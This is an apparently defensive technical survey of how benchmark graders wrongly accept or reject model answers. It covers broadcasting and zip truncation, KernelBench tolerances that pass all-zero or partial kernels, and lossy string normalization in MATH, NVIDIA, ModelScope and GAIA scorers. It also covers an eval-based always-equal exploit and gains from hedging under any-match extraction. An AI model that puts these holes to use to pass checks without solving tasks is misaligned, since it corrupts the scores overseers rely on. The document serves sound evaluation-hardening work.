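NumPy can compare arrays of different shapes by broadcasting, which repeats a single number, or any dimension of length 1, until the shapes match. If a task expects `[0.5, 0.5, 0.5]` and the program returns the number 0.5, `allclose` returns true. A program that computes only the first row of a matrix also passes if all the expected rows are the same.

In the most extreme case, an empty output passes any `np.allclose` test that expects an array of one number. NumPy can stretch a dimension of length 1 to length 0, which leaves no elements to compare, and "all elements are close" is true when there are none. For example, `np.allclose(np.array([]), np.array([0.5]))` returns true.

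Broadcasting can also make a grader reject correct values. If the expected array is `[1, 2]` and the program returns the same numbers as a column, NumPy stretches both into two-by-two arrays and compares 1 with 2. Checking that the shapes are equal before calling `allclose` removes the false acceptances but still rejects the column. To accept the column, the grader has to reshape it first, which is appropriate only if the task didn't specify a shape.

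For ordinary Python lists, the usual source of trouble is `zip`, which pairs the elements of two lists and stops at the end of the shorter one:

```python
all(math.isclose(a, b) for a, b in zip(result, expected))
```

A grader that compares elements using `zip(result, expected)` passes `[1, 2]` when the expected list is `[1, 2, 3]`, and it passes an empty list for any expected list. Since Python 3.10, `zip(result, expected, strict=True)` raises an error if the lengths differ. Dictionaries have the same problem if the grader loops over the keys of the result, because an empty dictionary has no keys to check.

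ModelScope's grader can accept a matrix with missing or extra entries. When the answer and the reference are both boxed matrices, it checks that they have the same number of rows and that their first rows have the same length, then pairs the entries of each row with `zip`. If the reference has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), an answer with rows (1, 2) and (3) passes because the grader never checks the missing 4. An answer with second row (3, 4, 99) also passes. The original Qwen2.5-Math code compares the length of every row, so somebody introduced the error when simplifying it.

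### Tolerance in GPU kernel grading

In the KernelBench benchmark, tolerance, shape and choice of input all affect the verdict. The benchmark tests how well models write GPU kernels, which are programs that perform an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. The model is given a PyTorch program and asked for a faster version with the same outputs. The grader runs both on a few random inputs and compares the results with PyTorch's `allclose`, which uses the same formula as NumPy's.

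METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes an absolute tolerance of 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes more recent code that sets both the absolute and relative tolerances to 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers.

One task is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive values that sum to 1. Each row has 393,216 elements, so the average correct output is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 4,000 times smaller than a tolerance of 10⁻². A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that such kernels pass 4 of the first 60 tasks at the 16-bit tolerance and 2 of them, including softmax, at the 32-bit tolerance.

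Two kernels that models wrote in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues passed in this way. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 elements, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The team's harness scored it as 1.741 times faster than PyTorch, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and scored as 283 times faster, which is physically impossible for this operation. The tighter 32-bit tolerance would have caught the chunked kernel, whose values were around 10⁻³. It would probably have missed the other, because every correct value in this task is below 10⁻⁵. Neither kernel came from training against this grader, so models can produce such errors without being rewarded for them.

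Researchers had already tried to remove these tasks. METR dropped 45 of 250 tasks because it considered them flawed, including every task whose outputs were all between −0.01 and 0.01. The benchmark's maintainers then repaired many tasks with outputs near zero in Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*. The same release enlarged many inputs to make running times long enough to measure. A longer row makes softmax outputs smaller, because more values share a sum of 1. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first draft of their own benchmark, where one task's largest output was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

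### Faults that the KernelBench grader misses

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported KernelBench's best-known error rate in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They re-examined a published set of generated kernels and found that the benchmark overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. They attributed this to the test inputs, which varied the numbers in the arrays but never their shapes or memory layout. A kernel that works for only one size therefore passes, and a tighter tolerance would not catch it because its output is correct at the size the grader tests.

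In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of tolerance and inputs by planting faults in working kernels. They applied 124 rules, such as changing a plus to a minus or skipping the last row of a sum, to produce 10,303 faulty versions. They counted only the 7,384 faults that they had exposed with a valid input. The official check, with five random inputs and both tolerances at 10⁻², missed 16.9 percent of these.

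| Kind of fault | Faults | Missed | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | `+` becomes `-` |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | swapped axes |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | different choice between tied values |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | last part of an array skipped |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | parallel threads no longer wait for each other |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | 32-bit value stored in 16 bits |

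The precision figure comes largely from one rule, which stores a result in 16 bits before returning it. This usually changes a value by at most 0.05 percent, well within the tolerance, and the check missed 169 of the 183 faults of this type. It missed about half of the other 88 precision faults. The 32-bit tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that Agarwal and colleagues quote would probably catch many of the 16-bit faults, so the current code may miss fewer. These percentages also depend on which faults the rules create, and models may make different errors in different proportions.

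Some faults go undetected at any tolerance. The random inputs that Du and colleagues describe lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, leaves such inputs unchanged, so a kernel can omit it and still match the reference exactly, no matter how many inputs are drawn from that range.

KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of KernelBench, varies the inputs and tightens the tolerance to 10⁻³ for 32-bit numbers. Du and colleagues found that it detected 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official check, with 4.0 points coming from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that the inputs matter most and the tolerance is secondary, partly because its stricter checker disagreed with the loose one 1,487 times in one direction and 14 times in the other. But a checker that differed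 only in its smaller tolerance would also disagree almost entirely in one direction, so we can't tell from these counts which matters more. Du and colleagues' breakdown is better evidence, although their new inputs only rescaled the original numbers. They didn't vary the shapes, so the 4.0 points probably understate what better inputs could add.

Test inputs can also be so harsh that correct code fails. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the differences grow with the size of the numbers. If positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the correct output is small while the rounding error is still large. When Du and colleagues multiplied the mixed-sign inputs to a 4,096-term sum by 300, a correct kernel failed.

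*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) proposed testing kernels with a wide variety of random inputs. Du and colleagues had no released code to follow, so they rebuilt the method from its description, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own version, which uses a separate tolerance for each operation and number format, passed all 15 correct kernels in its main test and caught all 9 faulty ones. The false rejections may therefore come from the reconstruction.

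Choosing inputs for each task worked much better than adding random ones. With two selected inputs per task, Du and colleagues detected 98.0 percent of the faults, compared with 83.1 percent for the five official inputs. When they selected the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, they detected 94.8 percent.

### Choosing a tolerance

Integer answers need no tolerance. A grader should compare them as integers, because converting them to floats can make different values equal. Python's floats can represent every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. `float()` rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, so even `==` can accept an off-by-one answer after the conversion. `math.isclose` makes the same conversion internally.

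For decimal answers, the question should state a precision and the tolerance should follow from it. If the reference is 0.33 and the question asks for two decimal places, a tolerance of half a unit in the last place, 0.005, accepts 0.333 and rejects 0.322, which passed with the tolerance of 0.01 in the earlier example. An answer of 0.326 still passes. A grader can reject it by requiring exactly 0.33, but then it also rejects answers with more digits than the question asked for. If the question asks for significant figures, the tolerance has to scale with the reference. For 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴, half a unit in the third figure is 0.005 × 10⁻³⁴.

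Floating-point computations need an estimate of the rounding error. For a sum of $n$ numbers added one after another, a standard bound is approximately

$$|\text{error}| \le (n-1)\,u\sum_i |x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 terms, the bound is 0.024 percent of the sum of the absolute values. If all terms are positive, that is also 0.024 percent of the result, so a relative tolerance of 10⁻² is about 40 times looser than the worst case. If the absolute values add up to a million but the terms cancel to a total of 1, the bound is about 244. No fixed percentage of the result suits both cases, which is why the tolerance should depend on the size of the inputs as well as the output.

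Few operations have such a simple bound, but a grader's author can measure the error instead. Running the trusted program once in 64-bit arithmetic and several times in the working precision, with the operations in different orders, shows how much correct results differ, and the tolerance can be a small multiple of the largest difference. Sarkar's method also uses a 64-bit calculation as its reference. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, sets tolerances by number format for most tasks and runs each task a second time with a few greatly enlarged inputs.

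Small outputs need a check that scales with them. Agarwal and colleagues divide the total error by the total size of the correct output:

$$\frac{\|\hat y-y\|_F}{\|y\|_F} < 0.02,$$

where $\hat y$ is the kernel's output, $y$ is the correct one and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared elements. An output of all zeros has an error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are, so it fails. They also require the largest single error to be less than 5 percent of the largest correct value.

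Both measures can still miss errors in small elements next to large ones. If the correct output is (1000, 1) and a kernel returns (1000, 0), each measure gives 0.001 and the wrong output passes. An elementwise test would catch the error, so a careful grader would use one alongside a whole-array measure. Agarwal and colleagues add checks that don't depend on a tolerance for the whole array, such as measuring the fraction of the output that the kernel wrote, and they check that softmax rows sum to 1.

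Quantization tasks store numbers in very few bits, so even correct solutions have larger errors. For these tasks, KernelBenchX requires an output to pass three tests. One of them, cosine similarity, compares only the direction of two arrays, so it would give a perfect score to an output with every value doubled. The limit on relative error, between 5 and 10 percent depending on the task, would reject that output.

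For a few tasks, no tolerance can separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Du and colleagues ran two of KernelBench's reference programs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and found that the results differed by more than the benchmark allows. One program, a neural network that repeatedly applies softmax and rescales the result, had differences as large as 0.74, and 9,379 values fell outside the tolerance. A kernel with the same rounding errors as the 32-bit reference would fail against the 64-bit result, and a tolerance wide enough to pass it would also pass many incorrect outputs. Such a task needs different inputs or a more stable calculation before a grader can use it.

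## String normalization and symbolic matching

A numeric tolerance helps only if both answers are already numbers. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a markup language in which one half is written `\frac{1}{2}`, so a grader must convert the answer and the reference to a common form before comparing them.

Normalization is a function $N$ that turns one string into another. An answer $a$ passes against a reference $r$ if $N(a) = N(r)$. Unlike matching within a tolerance, this relation is transitive, so it sorts all strings into separate classes, and the grader accepts every string in the reference's class. The grader is safe only if all strings in a class mean the same thing as answers to the question.

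Most normalizers apply a list of rules in order:

$$N = N_k \circ \cdots \circ N_2 \circ N_1.$$

Once a normalization step makes two strings identical, no later step can separate them. A rule added at the end can therefore fix a false rejection, but it can't undo a wrong merge.

### Rules from the MATH benchmark

Many math graders use rules that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for MATH, a 2021 benchmark of competition problems. The header of one such grader on Hugging Face describes the grader's logic as "largely copied" from the MATH release, with parts borrowed from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. According to the *is_equiv* documentation from AG2, a framework for building AI agents, the MATH comparison ignores formatting differences in units, fractions, square roots and unnecessary LaTeX. Ignoring the unit is reasonable if the question asks for a length in centimeters and the reference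 answer is just 5, but wrong if the model has to choose the unit.

The table gives the main rules as they appear in *HRA / llama /inference /util.py*, a user's copy of the code on Hugging Face. The examples follow from the source.

| Rule | Merges rightly | Merges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the string at `\text{` plus a space | `5\text{ cm}` and `5` | `5\text{ cm}` and `5\text{ m}` |
| Delete degree signs | `30^\circ` and `30` | `\sin 30^\circ` and `\sin 30` |
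| Delete `\$` | `\$5` and `5` | `\$50` and `50`, if the answer is 50 cents |
| Delete `\%` | `50\%` and `50`, if the question asks for a percentage | `50\%` and `50`, if it asks for a number |
| Drop a left-hand side of up to two characters | `x=5` and `5` | `x=5` and `y=5` |
| Delete `\left` and `\right` | `\left(1,2\right)` and `(1,2)` | `\leftarrow` and `\rightarrow` |
| Delete spaces | `x + 1` and `x+1` | `3 1/2` and `31/2` |
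| Add missing braces to fractions | `\frac12` and `\frac{1}{2}` | none |
| Rewrite a slash between integers | `1/2` and `\frac{1}{2}` | none |
| Rewrite `0.5` | `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` | none |

The `x=5` example matters if a question asks for the equation of a line, because one of these lines is vertical and the other is horizontal. In the mixed number example, two rules interact. Deleting the space turns `3 1/2` into `31/2`, and the slash rule then makes it a well-formed fraction equal to 15.5.

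The reason given for the unit rule in a code comment is that `\text{` followed by a space "only ever occurs (at least in the val set) when describing units". That describes MATH's validation set, but a model can write anything after the command. The rule reduces both `\text{ Monday}` and `\text{ Friday}` to an empty string, so they match. It does not remove units written in plain text, so `5 cm` and `5 m` stay different, and `5 cm` fails string comparison with a reference of `5`.

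The rule for `0.5` applies to that string alone. An answer of 0.5 matches 1/2 as a string, but 0.25 does not match 1/4.

This copy also contains a serious error outside the rules. If normalization crashes, the code passes the first string twice to a second comparison function, which then compares the string with itself. A commented-out line shows that an earlier version compared the two original strings. Even a simple answer such as `\pi/2` causes a crash, because the slash rule tries to convert `\pi` to an integer and does not catch the resulting error. If the second function treats a string as equal to itself, an answer is marked correct whenever either it or the reference is `\pi/2`.

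### Longer lists of rules

The graders from NVIDIA and ModelScope delete more than the original MATH code does. NVIDIA's follows rules from Minerva, a mathematical language model that Google introduced in 2022.

| Grader | Rule | Merges rightly | Merges wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Keep only the text after the last `=` | `x = 5` and `5` | `x - 1 = 0` and `x - 7 = 0` |
| NVIDIA | Delete the article "a" and the space after it | `a circle` and `circle` | `3a + b` and `3 + b` |
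| NVIDIA | Delete listed units | `5 dollars` and `5` | `5 dollars` and `5 cents` |
| NVIDIA | Remove an overline | `\overline{AB}` and `AB` | `0.\overline{3}` and `0.3` |
| NVIDIA | Delete commas if only digits remain | `1,234` and `1234` | `1,2` and `12` |
| ModelScope | Delete listed words | `5 hours` and `5` | `20% increase` and `20% decrease` |
| ModelScope | Delete outer parentheses, then ignore commas in numbers | `(5)` and `5` | `(12,3)` and `(1,23)` |

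NVIDIA's first rule treats all equations with zero on the right-hand side as equivalent. If a question asks for the equation of a plane and the reference answer ends in "= 0", the answer "0" passes, and so does the equation of any other plane written in that form.

The grader's list of deletions includes "sue" and "childrentickets", which look like leftovers from individual word problems. The code deletes every string on the list, even inside longer words. "5 km" becomes `5`, but "5 kilometers" loses only "meters" and becomes `5kilo`, so the grader marks it wrong when the reference answer is 5.

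According to a comment in ModelScope's code, the grader's list of units comes mainly from MathQA, a collection of word problems. The list includes several pairs of opposites, such as "east" and "west", "am" and "pm", and "profit" and "loss", as well as single letters that can stand for variables. If a triangle has side `a` and height `h`, the grader removes these letters, reducing both `a/2` and `h/2` to `/2`, and accepts one for the other.

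A modified copy of the Qwen2.5-Math grader on Hugging Face converts answers to lowercase, which merges variables that differ only in case. Suppose the reference is `R-r`, the width of a ring with outer radius `R` and inner radius `r`. After lowercasing, the reference becomes `r-r`, so an answer of 0 passes.

The same program rounds very small numbers, such as 5.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, to two significant figures before comparing them as strings. It treats any number less than 1 as small, including every negative number. It therefore rounds −1234 and −1201 to the same string and accepts one for the other.

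To calculate fractions, this copy also passes each answer to `eval`, which runs text as Python code. A model could write a Python expression in its answer box that creates an always-equal object like the ones described earlier. The program would then compare that object with the reference using `==`, and the answer would pass against any nonzero number.

A grader can keep units instead of deleting them. *Source code for camel.verifiers.physics_verifier* from CAMEL-AI, another agent framework, parses units into symbolic objects, which keeps centimeters distinct from meters.

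### The GAIA scorer

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants. Its answers are short strings, numbers or lists, and the reference answer determines which comparison the scorer on Hugging Face uses.

If Python can convert the reference to a number, the scorer deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the model's answer and compares the values exactly. It rightly accepts "$1,700" for 1700, but it also accepts "1,7" for 17, although "1,7" could stand for 1.7 or the two numbers 1 and 7.

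If an answer can't be converted to a number, the scorer replaces it with infinity, which normally makes it fail. But Python also converts the word "Infinity" to infinity. If that word were the reference, perhaps as the title of a film, every answer that isn't a number would pass.

If the reference contains a comma or semicolon and Python can't parse it as a number, GAIA's scorer splits it into a list and compares the elements in order. Python doesn't accept commas in numbers, so a reference of "1,000" would become a list of 1 and 0. The answer "1000" would then fail and "1, 0" would pass. Storing reference numbers without commas can avoid this.

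For all other references, the scorer deletes spaces and punctuation and converts the text to lowercase. A comment gives the reason for deleting spaces, which is that "sea gull" should match "seagull". Deleting punctuation is much riskier when the text contains a number or a symbol:

| Reference | Wrong answer that passes | Normalized form of both |
|---|---|---|
| `-5 °C` | `5 °C` | `5°c` |
| `3.14 m` | `314 m` | `314m` |
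| `3/4` | `34` | `34` |
| `1 1/2 cups` | `112 cups` | `112cups` |
| `C++` | `C#` | `c` |

In the first two rows, the scorer accepts the wrong answer because the reference includes a unit. If the reference were just `-5` or `3.14`, the scorer would compare numbers and reject the wrong answer. How often these errors could occur in GAIA depends on how many of its references mix numbers with other text.

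In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight agent benchmarks, including GAIA. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's exploit agent scored about 98 percent on GAIA without solving any tasks. Buntz describes the main problem as a failure to isolate agents from the systems that score them, and doesn't mention colliding answers. The score is not evidence that normalization errors are common, because an agent can only exploit a collision by submitting a string that normalizes to the same form as the reference, and to do that it would already have to know something close to the answer.

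Members of the same team later audited ten benchmarks, not including GAIA. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places weak string matching among the least severe of its eight classes of flaws.

### Testing whether the difference is zero

String rules can't match $(x+1)^2$ with $x^2+2x+1$ unless somebody writes a rule for expanding squares. Symbolic matching handles such cases with algebra. The grader parses both strings into SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. If it gets zero, the answer passes:

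$$(x+1)^2-(x^2+2x+1)=0.$$

OpenAI's grader for PRM800K, a dataset of model solutions to MATH problems, uses SymPy in this way, according to a copy on Hugging Face. The ModelScope grader and the modified Qwen grader do the same after trying simpler comparisons.

No program can decide for every expression whether it equals zero. Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968 for a class of expressions built from ordinary functions such as sine and the absolute value. SymPy sometimes fails to simplify the difference between two equal expressions to zero, so the grader rejects a correct answer. This failure doesn't let wrong answers through. False acceptances usually come from steps before the subtraction, or from questions that ask for more than the right value.

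**Partial parsing.** A parser may read only part of an answer. The grader then treats all answers with the same readable part as equal, as it would if a string rule had deleted the rest. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the grader the company's public leaderboard used before Math-Verify read the plane $2x+4y+z-19=0$ as the number 0, which is also what Minerva's rule about the last equals sign produces. Among its examples of improved extraction, the post lists 4 as Math-Verify's reading of a boxed 41. This could be a typo, but a grader that did read 41 as 4 would accept 41 when the reference answer is 4.

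To compare two equations, ModelScope's grader moves everything in each equation to one side and checks whether the difference between the results is zero. The equations $x+2y=3$ and $2x+4y=6$ describe the same line, but $x+2y-3$ and $2x+4y-6$ differ, so the grader rejects a correct answer. Accepting any nonzero constant multiple would fix this. Zero must be excluded because multiplying an equation by it gives $0=0$, which is true everywhere and not just on the line.

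**Tuples and intervals.** The string `(1,2)` can mean a point in the plane or the open interval between 1 and 2. Some graders ignore the type of bracket so that a model can write a pair of solutions as either `(1,2)` or `[1,2]`. But in an interval, the brackets show whether the endpoints are included. The modified Qwen grader accepts the closed interval `[1,2]` for the open interval `(1,2)`, and ModelScope's accepts `[1,2)` for `(1,2]`. The string `(1,2)` alone doesn't determine which rule applies, so the answer type has to be stored with the question.

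Whether $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ depends on what $x$ can be. The two are equal for nonnegative numbers, but for $x=-3$ the root is 3. By default, SymPy allows a variable to be any complex number, so it doesn't simplify $\sqrt{x^2} - x$ to zero. A grader that relies on this check rejects a correct answer when the problem defines $x$ as a positive length. Declaring all variables positive fixes this, but the grader then also accepts $x$ where the correct answer is $|x|$.

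SymPy is less careful when it cancels terms. It simplifies

$$\frac{x^2-1}{x-1}-(x+1)$$

to zero, although the fraction is undefined at $x=1$. This makes no difference to most algebra problems, but it matters if the question asks for a function with its domain.

Symbolic matching can accept an answer in the wrong form. Suppose a question asks a model to factor $x^2-5x+6$ and the reference is $(x-2)(x-3)$. If the model copies the polynomial from the question, the difference between its answer and the reference is zero, so it passes without doing the task, as with the product 17 × 23 earlier. Similarly, a model asked to write a fraction in lowest terms can pass by repeating the unreduced fraction.

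### What Math-Verify counts as equal

Math-Verify does more than the difference test. Hugging Face's post lists five comparisons that the old leaderboard grader rejected and Math-Verify accepts, some of which are safer to accept than others.

The first matches 1/3 with 0.333333, which is helpful if the question allows a decimal. The match is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, because a model can find the decimal numerically without deriving the fraction.

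The second matches $7\sqrt{1/2}$ with $7\sqrt{0.5}$. These are exactly equal, so the match is wrong only if the question requires a particular form.

The third matches "k = 1" with "1". The variable name adds nothing when a question asks for the value of `k`, but when it asks for a line and the correct answer is $x=1$, a bare 1 is incomplete. A grader that drops the variable from both answers, as the MATH rules do, makes a worse error because it also accepts $y=1$.

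The fourth rule treats two matrices as equal if they have the same shape and equal entries. That is what matrix equality means, so the rule adds no risk of its own, but it can still give wrong results if the comparison of entries is weak, for example because its tolerance is too loose.

The fifth matches {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}. Sets ignore order and repetition, which is right for the solutions of an equation. Treating an answer as a set would be wrong if the question asks for the terms of a sequence or for roots listed with their multiplicities. The polynomial $(x-1)^2(x-4)$ has the roots 1, 1 and 4, and a set can't record that 1 occurs twice.

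The parser also makes some different answers equivalent before the comparison. The post shows it reading "100%" as 1, which is correct for a probability. But if the question asks for a percentage and the reference is "100%", a bare answer of 1, meaning 1 percent, has the same parsed value. A copy of the library's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, says the parser also normalizes units. The parser reads 10 cm as 10, so Math-Verify has the same weakness with units as the older string rules.

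Some errors come from the programs that call Math-Verify. The library's asymmetric comparison blocks copied inequalities only if the caller passes the reference and the answer in the right order. In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a comment reads "Order matters!" and lists the reference first.

*Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* from PyTorch passes the model's answer as the first argument to Math-Verify, which treats it as the reference. If both strings parse correctly, an inequality copied from the problem is therefore accepted when the correct answer is an interval, which Hugging Face wanted to prevent. The code uses a string comparison instead if Math-Verify is unavailable or raises an error. This comparison deletes all commas, so the points (12,3) and (1,23) become identical.

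### The leaderboard correction

Developers added most of these rules to stop graders from rejecting correct answers. Such rejections had distorted a widely used ranking, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared open-weight models on several tasks, including 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 submitted models with Math-Verify. Scores rose by an average of 4.66 percentage points, or about 61 problems.

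The errors had affected some models far more than others. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, while NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the math ranking. The old grader penalized particular ways of writing an answer, so it partly ranked models by style. If it had rejected the same share of correct answers from every model, it would have lowered all the scores but kept most of the order.

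These numbers strongly support replacing the old grader, but they support each new equivalence rule less strongly. Hugging Face attributes DeepSeek's gain to boxed answers that the old grader couldn't extract, which is a separate issue from whether "k = 1" should equal "1". It believes better handling of sets and matrices explains why algebra gained the most, at 8.27 points. It does not report how much of the overall gain came from extraction, parsing or comparison, or how many of the newly accepted answers were wrong, so the 4.66 points could include false acceptances.

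Xin's audit suggests that the most useful permissive rules are also the safest. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 79.9 percent of the rewritten correct answers it was supposed to handle, and 93.0 percent of its failures involved whitespace or punctuation, such as a final period. A string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math grader accepted 95.2 percent. Without the synthetic references, which Xin added to cover rare types of answers, the rates were 84.1 and 87.8 percent, respectively. Ignoring a final period fixes a common false rejection and almost never merges two different answers. Deleting the period inside `3.14 m`, as the GAIA scorer does, is much riskier.

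There is little direct evidence on how often normalization passes wrong answers in practice. The DeepSeek-Math normalizer rejected every off-by-one answer in Xin's test, but this test was unlikely to expose false acceptances because string rules mostly delete text around the digits. Xin also classified units and text wrappers as ambiguities in the specification, so matching 5 cm with 5 m would not have counted as a false acceptance.

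Huang and colleagues found that rule-based graders had precision above 99 percent, which suggests that these graders rarely accept wrong answers in ordinary model outputs. This is plausible because a wrong answer passes through normalization only if it differs from the reference in something the rules ignore. Calculation mistakes usually change the number, and even mistakes in converting units normally change the digits. The risk is greater when the answer depends on the ignored part, as in a question about whether a price rose or fell by 20 percent.

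NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a guide for people who write graders, recommends the simplest rule that accepts all valid answers to a task, and normalized matching only when formatting differences don't matter. Developers can't follow this advice with a single list of rules for thousands of different questions, because the same percent sign or bracket is formatting in one question and part of the answer in another.

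## Answer extraction with hedged or multiple answers

Normalization and symbolic matching both start from an answer that the grader has extracted from the model's output. Extraction is harder when the output contains several candidates, which can happen when the model corrects itself, works through different cases or gives two results without choosing between them. If a grader credits whichever candidate matches the reference, a model can pass without giving a single final answer.

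### Extraction rules in use

A first-match rule takes the first text that fits a pattern. An example in the documentation of Verifiers, a library for training and evaluating language models, returns the first run of digits, so it extracts 42 from "The answer is 42 units". It would also extract 5 from −5 and 3 from 3.14.

A last-match rule assumes that models put their conclusion at the end. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, has such a rule in its evaluator for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The evaluator can ask a language model to extract the answer, and the prompt tells that model to take the final boxed expression if there are several. (The LaTeX command `\boxed{12}` draws a frame around 12, and many models learn to write their final answers this way.)

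Other graders look for the answer only in a marked position. The parser from PyTorch reads the text between answer tags, and the strict method in XTuner requires a number after four hash signs. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, one setting switches between searching for an answer phrase and accepting only a boxed answer.

If the answer slot is missing, some graders fall back on the last number in the text. The grading code in *answer extraction*, a file on Hugging Face, deletes all commas before it looks for that number, so it extracts 35 from an output that ends with the two solutions "3,5".

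An any-match rule collects several answers and passes the output if one of them matches the reference.

Suppose a club has four members. There are 12 ways to choose a president and a secretary, and 6 ways to choose a committee of two. A model asked for one of these counts writes: "If order matters, the answer is `\boxed{12}`. If not, it is `\boxed{6}`. Both counts start from 4 members."

| Rule | Extracted | Officers (reference 12) | Committee (reference 6) |
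|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 12 | pass | fail |
| Last number | 4 | fail | fail |
| First box | 12 | pass | fail |
| Last box | 6 | fail | pass |
| Any box | 12 and 6 | pass | pass |
| "Answer:" line only | nothing | fail | fail |
| "Answer:" line, else last box | 6 | fail | pass |
| Exactly one box | nothing | fail | fail |
| Reference appears anywhere in the output | whole output | pass | pass |

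The output does not give a single final answer to either question, but the any-box rule and the whole-output search pass it for both. The first-box and last-box rules each pass it for one question, and which one depends only on the order in which the model wrote the two cases. The last-number rule extracts 4, which the model never gave as an answer, and would pass the output if the reference were 4.

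### Several answers in Math-Verify

Math-Verify tries later matches first and, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, returns the first one it can convert to a SymPy expression. It therefore mostly follows a last-match rule and should extract 6 from the club example.

The last answer therefore counts only if it parses. If a model boxes 12 and then replaces it with something the parser can't parse, Math-Verify can grade the 12 instead.

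A grader also has to handle answers that belong together. A model that solves $x^2-3x+2=0$ may put each root in its own box, and a grader that reads only the last box will reject a correct solution. Math-Verify can join such boxes into one answer, but an early version joined too many. Hugging Face's *Releases*, the library's change log, gives the example "\boxed{1} ahhh no it's \boxed{2}", which that version read as the combined answer 1, 2. It would have wrongly rejected this output if the reference was 2, and accepted it if the reference was the set {1, 2}, even though the output explicitly retracts 1.

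Version 0.4.1 fixed this case by no longer joining unconnected boxes. Versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 changed the treatment of multiple boxes again, so the verdict on such an output can depend on the installed version.

Math-Verify's documented procedure joins multiple answers rather than using an any-match rule, which would check each candidate separately. A joined answer of {1, 2} does not equal a reference of 1, so a model gains nothing by naming both values when the question has one answer. However, a program can create an any-match rule by calling Math-Verify several times on one output.

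### What a model gains by hedging

Suppose a model has narrowed a problem down to $n$ candidates, all equally likely to be correct, and lists $k$ of them. The reference is among those $k$ with probability $k/n$. An any-match rule therefore passes the output with that probability, while a rule that grades only one of the listed answers passes it with probability $1/n$:

$$P_{\text{any}}=\frac{k}{n}, \qquad P_{\text{single}}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

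If a grader accepts a response when any listed answer matches, a model guessing among five equally likely candidates can raise its chance of passing from 20 to 60 percent by listing three, and to 100 percent by listing all five. The higher pass rate doesn't reflect any better ability to solve the problem. On the AIME, the model could pass every question by listing all 1,000 possible answers, if the grader extracted them all.

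The candidates are rarely equally likely. If their probabilities are $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_n$, an answer that lists the $k$ most likely candidates passes an any-match rule with probability $p_1+p_2+\dots+p_k$. Each added candidate raises this probability or leaves it unchanged, so listing as many as possible maximizes the chance of passing. For example, if a model's first choice has a probability of 50 percent and its second 30 percent, naming both raises its chance of passing from 50 to 80 percent.

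A rule that selects one answer without using the reference cannot have an expected score above $p_1$, the probability that the most likely candidate is correct. This holds whether the rule takes the first box, the last box or the third number, because it grades only one candidate. An any-match rule has a higher expected score because it effectively uses the reference to choose which answer to grade.

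Under an any-match rule, listing several answers resembles pass@k, which gives a model several attempts and counts a success if any of them is right. A list can raise the score more than independent attempts because it can avoid repeats. If five candidates are equally likely, three independent guesses include the right one with probability $1-(4/5)^3$, or 48.8 percent, while a list of three different answers includes it 60 percent of the time. A benchmark with this rule may therefore report one attempt per question when some models effectively had several.

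If a grader must accept lists, it can divide the credit for a correct answer by the number of answers listed. When $n$ candidates are equally likely, a list of $k$ of them earns $1/k$ with probability $k/n$, an average of $1/n$, which is the same as for a single guess. When the listed answers have unequal probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, with $p_1$ the largest, the average credit is $(p_1+\dots+p_k)/k$, which is never more than $p_1$.

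### Substring tests

A substring test skips extraction and checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the output. FlexRAG, a toolkit for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has a measure called "generation_accuracy" that works this way:

```python
any(gold in response for gold in golds)
```

Here `golds` is a list of acceptable references and `response` is the model's whole answer. Accepting any of several references is reasonable, since "New York City" and "NYC" may both be right. The weak part is `gold in response`, which accepts a match anywhere in the output, whatever the response says about the reference. If the reference is "Paris", both "It is not Paris" and "It could be London, Paris or Rome" pass.

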